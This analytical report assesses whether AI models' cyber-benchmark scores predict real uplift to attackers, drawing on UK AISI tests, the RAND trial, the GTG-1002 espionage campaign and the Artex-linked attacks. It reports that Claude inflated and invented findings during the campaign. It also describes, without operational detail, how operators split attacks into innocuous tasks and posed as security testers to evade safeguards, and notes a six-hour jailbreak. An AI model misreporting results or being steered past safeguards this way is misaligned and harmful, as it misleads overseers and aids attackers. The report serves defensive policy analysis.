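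False alarms also affect defenders and attackers differently. A defender with 100 reports has to check them all, because any one could be serious, while an attacker needs only one that works. But an attacker usually has to test the reports on a live system, where each failed attempt might alert someone. Defenders can test theirs on a safe copy and ask the engineers who built the system.

Defenders have a further advantage if they search first, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once a department has fixed it, however good their model is. Fixing flaws quickly therefore matters as much as finding them quickly. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported that its findings still had to go through the ordinary process for fixing software, with people deciding which flaws to fix first.

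RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued in a commentary that if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something that AI does not, such as rare skills, attacks on physical equipment and help from insiders. This is plausible, but it assumes that both sides use the tools equally well. A hospital with an understaffed IT department may leave known flaws open for months while a criminal group searches for them every day.

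The two trials show that models can find serious flaws in real systems, which had been uncertain when most of the evidence came from exercises. Neither trial measured uplift, because there was no comparison group working without the models.

### Criticism of the government's response

After the April letter, The Record reported that some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, thought early claims about Mythos risked overstating the scale of the immediate threat. It also noted that earlier AI tools had prompted similar warnings. Schneier still thought the steady spread of hacking tools was reason enough for organisations to reassess their defences, which is close to the government's advice.

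Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, thinks the government asks too little of AI developers. He told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, including about the data that goes into models and how developers govern it. He doubted that developers would agree to this voluntarily.

The government's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not meet his demand. According to ITPro, it would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require them all to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would fall on possible victims and their suppliers, while developers' dealings with AISI would remain voluntary. More complete reporting would still help the NCSC tell whether a rise like November's comes from more attacks or from more victims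 coming forward.

For the Cyber Shield, the NCSC plans to develop "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, sometimes without waiting for a person. The agents would share their findings across organisations and could block a malicious website nationwide. The NCSC wants to begin with government and critical services. The plan has drawn more detailed criticism.

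In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, security companies generally welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations could keep up. Michael Adjej of Illumio said old equipment and slow updates would stop most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the findings of a national vulnerability scanner. The government's own pilot had that problem on a small scale, as findings arrived faster than people could deal with them.

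Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argued that the Cyber Shield may address the wrong problem. In his experience, many organisations have weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration, which attackers can exploit without advanced AI. He also thought an AI agent would often miss such failures. AISI's cloud test is evidence against that last point, since models found this kind of configuration fault, though they would help less where managers refuse to pay for monitoring.

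Haigh had already conceded some of this when he set out the plans, writing that the Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that the NCSC and government could not build or run it alone. The NCSC was still working out how outside partners could join, so it could not yet answer Marriott's question about who would fix what the agents found.

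## Do the scores predict help to attackers?

The NCSC's advice assumes that models with high test scores would also help real attackers. AISI's cyber tests don't measure that help. In Zero Energy, for example, the models worked alone. Getting from a score to uplift takes five further premises:

- The tests resemble the work of a real attack.
- Attackers can get a model about as capable as the one AISI tested.
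- Attackers can operate the model and gain initial access to a target.
- Defenders don't stop the attack.
- Lack of skill was what held the attackers back.

If even one of these is false for an attacker, a model may help them very little, however well it scores. All five could be true when a gang attacks dental surgeries but false when the same gang attacks a bank.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model is useless to attackers. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument needs tests that cover everything attackers might want from a model, including help with only part of an attack.

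### How closely the tests resemble an attack

Some of the doubts come from the testers. In a February 2025 talk, Ghanem said that capture-the-flag tasks lack realism and complexity, and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's cyber ranges address part of this criticism. But in June 2026 the Government Cyber Coordination Centre still described tests in synthetic environments as a limited guide to how models perform in the real world.

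The best reply comes from tests on real products. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the product's maker. One, in the latest release of a widely used open-source database, let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages change or delete them too.

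GPT-6 Astra's skill therefore extends beyond practice exercises. The model also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

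This is good evidence that such a model cannot break into every system, but much weaker evidence that it would be of little use to criminals, because few organisations are fully hardened. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, thought that using the model for attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the model's skill at two parts of an attack, writing an exploit and finding a flaw to exploit.

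Epoch AI found a large advance on exploits. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index includes AISI's short tasks and cyber ranges, so it is only partly independent support for AISI's results. But much of the jump came from tests that AISI did not build, such as ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws.

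The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline. Many of them were using Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, which offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. But earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

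The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. However, curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Both advantages would save time for attackers as well as defenders.

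Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos. He linked to an analysis by the security startup AISLE and added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good but needed more scaffolding from the user. If he is right, withholding one model from the public achieves little, and testing a model in a simple scaffold misses much of what a skilled attacker could do with it.

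There are two good replies to Schneier. First, GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was clearly better at writing exploits, according to Epoch AI. Second, Epoch AI describes AISLE as claiming that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program, and is also different from exploiting it. Building the extra scaffolding takes skill too, so Schneier's point is stronger for expert attackers than for novices, who would gain most from a model that needs less help.

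Critics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a cyber catastrophe. This is evidence against the view that a high score leads directly to disaster. It is weaker evidence about how much the model helps attackers, because OpenAI sold the model with safeguards, and an attacker who used it successfully would have no reason to announce it.

### Getting hold of a capable model

AISI tests most models with their safeguards off, so its scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get a model to do. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* found in October 2026 that every American frontier developer it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening of user requests, or special authorisation requirements.

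These restrictions have gaps. Booz Allen warned that models which refuse to carry out an attack may still help with vulnerability research, so someone could use a closed model to find a flaw and another tool to exploit it. Determined users can also get round refusals, as AISI's specialists did with ChatGPT in about six hours. Others can wait for open-weight models, which trailed closed models by four to seven months in AISI's July measurement. Most attackers probably can't get the full abilities of the newest models at release, but can get similar abilities within a year.

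### A controlled trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run the best direct test of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in other ways.

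The researchers grouped the challenges into three chains, each a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

The AI may still have had an effect. If, for example, half of the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and 30% finished without AI and 48% with it, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 21 points. The result would fit anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 40 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help.

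The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have given people enough basic skill and motivation to carry on. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was significant. These speeds are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish, the comparison would understate how much time it saved.

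Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards on.

An earlier study, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), also found no clear uplift. People attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one with a language model. The differences between the two attempts were not significant for novices (*p* = 0.34) or experts (*p* = 0.75). If the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time. Everyone used the model second and on a different challenge, so practice, tiredness or the choice of challenge could have hidden an effect or created one. The models of 2024 were also much weaker, so we can learn little from this study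 about those of 2026.

### From chatbots to agents

The RAND trial was soon out of date. Its participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most of the RAND participants had failed the harder challenges, even with AI and eight hours to work.

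The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges. If so, the uplift for a novice on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that agents remove much of the need for skill, but the follow-up had no new human participants. Researchers who had just run a large hacking trial knew what a successful run looked like and when the agent was stuck, which a real novice might not know. One model also benefited from progress another model had left on the target, so at least one of the times and costs was lower than it would have been on a fresh system.

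Findings differ on how much the user's skill matters when people work with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which many teams planned to work alongside an AI assistant but handed it entire tasks under pressure. Experienced users gave it better technical detail and got better results, while novices' vague prompts led to errors and failures. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of reverse engineering, found that novices using AI understood programs as well as experts did. However, false alarms made the AI a poor aid for finding vulnerabilities, and people still needed expertise to check its answers.

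In NeuroGrid, a larger, 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 were human-only. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with.

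Press accounts of the contest differ on who benefited. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The two articles may have measured skill differently. The contest therefore can't settle whether novices or experts gain more.

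In a study of people who misused its models, Anthropic found that the scaffolding the more dangerous users built set them apart. It let a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. This suggests that skill still matters for the most serious attacks. A novice can run a ready-made agent, but an attacker with a better scaffold can probably get more out of the same model. This gap could shrink as ordinary coding agents do more of what these scaffolds do.

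### AISI's tests of help with fraud

An attacker who can operate a model still has to get into the target, often by deceiving someone. AISI's cyber ranges can't test this because they have no real users, but its work on fraud provides some evidence about AI help with deception. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft.

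The researchers worked with police and policy experts to divide each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information, creating false identities or documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. They wrote two prompts for each stage, an opening question and a follow-up. They also varied the criminal's skill and resources, and whether the user admitted to planning a crime or claimed an innocent purpose, such as preparing a security talk.

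This produced 20,088 evaluations. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies from 1 to 6 on whether they provided usable attack materials and whether they gave better information than a web search. The shares for a score of 3 are inferred from the published figures.

| Score | Usable materials | Share | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Refusal or general advice | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
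| 3 | Tailored drafts that need more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4 to 6 | Ready-to-use materials or tools | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find insights | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave minimal practical help with complex crimes. The models most often helped by saving time on research. Innocent-sounding requests got more help than openly criminal ones or general jailbreaks.

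These scores combine skill with willingness, so a low score may mean that a capable model refused. "Uncensored" models, retrained to remove their safeguards, produced ready-to-use materials or better in 22.5% of replies, four times the overall rate of 5.6%. The overall rate therefore understates the help available to a criminal who can download one of these models. Even so, about 1,100 replies in the study were usable, and a fraudster can keep asking until one works.

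The framework doesn't measure uplift the way the RAND trial did, because nobody attempted the crimes with and without AI. Experts judged what a web search would provide, and no victims took part. On usable materials, the grader agreed with human experts at 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.85. The AI Security Institute noted that the study covered only text, while many new scams use AI-generated images, audio or video. A cloned voice might help someone impersonate a chief executive much more than a well-written email would.

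### Attacks against active defenders

A frequent objection to high scores is that AISI's targets aren't actively defended. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks while AI agents defended them. The defenders had 30 minutes before the attack to change passwords and tighten firewalls. They then watched for intruders and could block connections or lock accounts. The researchers ran ten experiments on each network, each lasting about six hours.

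The attacker won all ten experiments on a company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. On a military network, every experiment ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the defending model made no difference to who won on either network. In earlier work the paper cites, AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0% to 55%.

The military result may overstate the defenders' effect. In the earlier work, an AI attacker with no opposition needed about 48 hours to take over that kind of network completely, compared with four hours for a company network. Six hours might therefore have been too short even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. The researchers would need to repeat the experiments with no defender to find out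 whether the defenders had closed those routes.

Defensive tools can also help an attacker who takes control of them. In eight of the ten company experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the software the defender used to manage machines across the network, and controlled those machines through it. A company that buys more security software without protecting it could give an intruder another way to control its computers.

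Balassone works for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI, and the study tested AI defenders rather than a human team. Newer AI attackers would also be stronger, but they haven't improved equally at every skill. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting flaws, but in Irregular's short evasion tasks it averaged 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. A good security team may therefore still catch a model that would have taken over an unwatched network.

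Defenders can use AI too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) tested whether AI helped people with two defensive jobs. With AI, the 34 people who looked for phishing emails raised fewer false alarms, and the 24 who looked for intrusions missed fewer. The study is small, but Sperisen and colleagues make a similar point about larger evaluations, which usually measure attack but not how much AI helps defenders. They want future tests to include active defenders, though such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

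### Whether lack of skill was the obstacle

Even a model that works perfectly adds little if the attacker already had the skill or could buy it. Criminals trade stolen passwords, and some specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, include both kinds of crime among nine attack scenarios. They used language models to estimate how AI would change each scenario, and the models' answers often included obstacles other than skill, such as the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. These answers are language models' judgements rather than observations of criminals, but the obstacles are real, and better hacking skill would not remove them.

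The best reply is that AI agents might greatly help attackers who have little skill and lack money or trusted partners. According to Sperisen and colleagues, unskilled attackers until recently needed code written by better programmers to exploit even known flaws. An agent can now write that code when they ask for it.

Low prices can also help attackers who already have the skill. Suppose a model costs $168 per attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and succeeds against only 2% of real companies. An attacker who tried 500 companies would spend $84,000 and break into about ten. A 2% success rate would look poor in a test, but the attacks could still be profitable if each victim paid more than $8,400. Scores can therefore understate the danger of mass attacks, although 500 attempts would also give people many chances to notice and trace the attacker.

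Mai and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar criticism, that capability tests can misjudge risk by measuring only what a model can do and leaving out cost, barriers to entry and scale. For a state team, saving staff time on 50 operations may matter more than gaining a new technique. AISI's scores don't directly measure either effect, though its time and cost figures give some idea of the savings.

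### Turning scores into expected losses

Murray and colleagues tried to connect benchmark scores to the damage that attackers might cause. Each of their nine risk models covers one kind of attacker, target and method, such as a ransomware gang that attacks small companies. The expected loss per year is:

*L* = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from each success. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so *P* is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked.

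The table shows an illustrative calculation with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of initial access | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of locking the victim's files | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 4% | 7% |
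| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $16 million | $42 million |

In this example, AI makes the expected loss about 2.6 times as large, because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.75 times as likely to succeed.

The example also shows why a score on one part of an attack can mislead. If the AI did not help with initial access but was perfect at every later step, the attack's chance of success could not rise above 20%. And if faster security updates cut the chance of initial access to 10% in the scenario with AI, the loss would fall to $16.8 million, almost what it was without AI.

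To estimate the real values, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to report. Experts looked at the hardest task a model could solve and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had that model. They discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers treated each estimate as a range and sampled from the ranges to see how uncertain the final loss was.

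The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 already increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, though no single factor explained the increase in all of them. The expected loss fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of how the estimators handled uncertainty.

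The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They invited 43 experts, but only nine took part, and those nine covered one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five kinds of security expert, provided estimates for every scenario. For the scenario the human experts covered, their estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

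The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, a premise they would need to test. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, so the experts had to guess how solving a cryptography puzzle or exploiting a software flaw relates to writing a convincing scam email. Using AISI's scores instead would not solve this, because AISI's short tasks don't cover social engineering either.

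Such a model is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks AISI's scores exaggerate the danger might lower the chance that an attack gets past a security team, while someone who thinks the scores understate it might raise the number of attackers. The RAND trial could help narrow the range for novices, and experiments with active defenders could help narrow the range for the chance of success.

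The researchers also estimated losses for a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The human experts disagreed most at this level of skill about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview could solve essentially every task in Cybench.

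## What attackers have been seen to do

Records of real attacks provide some evidence of how many people will use a model to attack, and how often, which tests of the model can't show. The records can also show whether criminals and spies choose to use AI, whether they get into defended networks, and what they do when the model makes a mistake.

Everyone who reports an attack has only a partial view of it. A developer can read the requests that attackers send to its own models, but it can't see them using a rival's model or an open-weight model on a private computer. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-weight models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A victim sees strange logins and commands on its network, but usually can't tell what software produced them.

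*Attribution*, or deciding who carried out an attack, is also difficult. Attackers hide behind hijacked computers and stolen accounts, and governments often keep their evidence secret. Those who report attacks may also have their own interests. A developer that reports catching a hacking group shows that its monitoring works, but also advertises how capable its model is. A victim may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than to admit that the attacker got in with an old password.

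### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

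The group had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security companies testing defences. This got them past Claude's safeguards long enough to start the campaign, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity.

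A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, but a person had to approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and searched the stolen data for anything valuable. People made the final decision about what to take. Almost all the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace, number and pattern of its requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the person's share of the time was about 4% in the first example and 5% in the second.

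These figures show how the group divided the work between people and AI, but they don't measure how much AI added to the group's abilities. A state group with skilled staff might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more people. The few minutes of human work included the decisions to attack, and the estimate doesn't seem to count the work of building the framework.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into roughly one in seven of its targets. There is no way to know how many it would have got into without AI.

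Claude did more in this campaign than one would have expected from AISI's scores at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes. The campaign could still work because the framework kept each job small, people checked the results at important moments, and the group did not need to succeed against most of its targets.

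Anthropic linked the campaign to its own evaluations, in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, though one campaign is not enough to confirm a rate of growth.

### How strong Anthropic's evidence is

Anthropic published very little that outsiders could check. It named no victims, did not explain why it blamed China, and left out *indicators of compromise*, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that security teams use to check their own networks for the same attacker. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims and its methods, but without this information other researchers can't confirm the campaign's size or who was behind it.

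The claim that attackers used Claude heavily is the best-supported part of the account, because Anthropic could see the requests. Anthropic had a less direct view of what happened inside the victims' networks, because much of that information came through Claude, which sometimes reported successes that had not happened. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions, but it did not publish how.

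### Ready-made attack frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but by autumn 2026 attackers could use existing ones. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let a model run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to try next. Security testers originally developed them for authorised practice attacks.

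The NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving the frameworks, most prominently one called Artex. Some incidents took services offline or gave attackers a foothold for later activity, according to *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

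None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among them. The NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. It still described an uplift, because the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

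These reports are better evidence of real uplift than GTG-1002, because they come from many victims and describe help that even ordinary criminals can get. It is unclear how many incidents there were or how investigators identified the frameworks. The frameworks are easier to recognise because they are noisy, so the known cases may leave out attackers who use AI more quietly. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

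Attackers compromised the European Commission in October 2026, reportedly using Artex. Martin also reported an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

Infrawatch, a security company, counted 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 computers. The count does not measure the number of attacks or attackers, because legitimate testers use the same software and one person can run many copies.

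People still seem to play a part in these attacks. In July 2026 the NCSC said it had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks" that carried out a complete intrusion in real systems, according to SecurityWeek. The November warning was about human attackers working with models and frameworks, so it does not show that the NCSC had seen a fully autonomous attack by then.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

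On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, detected an intrusion attempt. It took a range of online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. The government's statements over the next few days differed in how firmly they blamed AI:

| Who | What they said |
|---|---|
| DWP, 28 November | It had experienced "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" |
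| Andy Burnham, prime minister, 30 November | "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" |
| Pat McFadden, work and pensions secretary, 30 November | His department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools |
| Downing Street, 30 November | The speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools |

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has confirmed that the cyberattack on it was deliberate. It said there was no evidence of customer data loss, although some of the affected systems held personal data. The DWP's statement comes from The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026), and the other statements come from Martin (2026), *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

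The government has not named a suspect, an AI tool or the agency that judged that the attackers had used AI. It also has not said whether a model carried out the attack or only helped human hackers. IBTimes UK pointed out that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

Speed is weak evidence that the intruder used AI, because ordinary software can also try thousands of passwords in minutes. Stronger evidence would be an intruder repeatedly reading error messages and adapting to each one within seconds, but the government has not described anything like this. The NCSC's warning two days before the attack makes AI use more plausible, though it may also have made officials quicker to suspect it.

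Canada's government made a similar claim about its own networks on 30 November. Neither government has shown its evidence, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026). Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation. If the UK government publishes enough detail, the findings could settle whether the DWP's attackers used AI.

### Why testing incidents don't count

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI's July incident was of the same kind.

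These incidents are evidence that models can act against real systems, but not evidence that they help attackers. No criminal had to obtain the model, bypass its safeguards or find a way to profit from the intrusion. Including these cases in a count of AI attacks would make criminals and states seem more active than they were.

### What the national counts show

The NCSC counts incidents from September to August. It gives the most serious ones a "nationally significant" rating.

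| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The 2024 figure comes from CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*, the 2025 figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the 2026 figures from ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. In the latest year, reports rose by 6%, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. AI models' scores on AISI's tests rose sharply over the same period.

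It is unclear whether serious attacks fell that much. In April 2026, Horne said that Britain was still facing about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, Britain would have faced about 120 from September through March, well above the 80 that the NCSC later reported for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed how it grades incidents, or Horne's figure may have been out of date, since the previous year's 204 incidents also average four a week.

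In June, Horne said the NCSC had dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that three-quarters of them came from or had links to hostile states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). These figures cover a different category of incident and a different period, so they can't explain the fall.

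The latest annual figures also end on 31 August 2026, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described.

AI developers' counts of banned accounts don't measure the number of attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but one attacker can open several accounts, and a banned user may never have attacked anyone. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so a larger number next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

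### Whether attacks changed as scores rose

In September 2026, Martin reported no rise in attacks to match the record rate of software fixes, but by late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some of these may have replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out without AI, so the total number of attacks may not have risen as much.

Attackers seem to be relying more on software flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites a Verizon report in which 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. If the number of other breaches stayed the same, breaches that started this way rose by about 80%. But their share would also have grown this much if their number stayed the same and other breaches fell by about 44%. AI could have contributed to the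 shift, but the percentages alone don't show that it did.

The evidence that attacks have become faster is more consistent. Claude carried out several operations a second at the peak of the GTG-1002 campaign. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC have all described attackers using agents that scan systems, test passwords and adapt, sometimes within minutes. Most of this evidence describes individual attacks, so it doesn't show how much the average attack has sped up.

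There is no clear sign that AI has made attacks more severe. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion, and those on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op cost between £270 million and £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK*. These attacks all happened before any model could complete an attack on AISI's simulated office network. The known effects of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 are much smaller, although damage from espionage can take years to discover.

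Even the timing of the recent rise is hard to interpret. The NCSC mainly blamed widely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the rise began in the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which might suggest a link with AISI's highest scores. The open-weight Kimi K3, which could sometimes take over AISI's simulated office network, had come out in July. Given the NCSC's explanation, scores for open models may be a better guide to the attacks of that autumn than scores for the best closed models, unless the resellers were also supplying those.

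Other things changed at the same time. Horne said in April that hostile states were now behind most nationally significant attacks, and political tension could make them more active regardless of what AI can do. Publicity about AI also encourages victims to report its use. To separate these causes, investigators would need to compare similar attacks with and without AI, including failed ones, and record which model and framework the attackers used. Victims rarely have that information, so developers would have to match their own records of misuse to particular intrusions. There may be no such records for open models running on an attacker's own computer.
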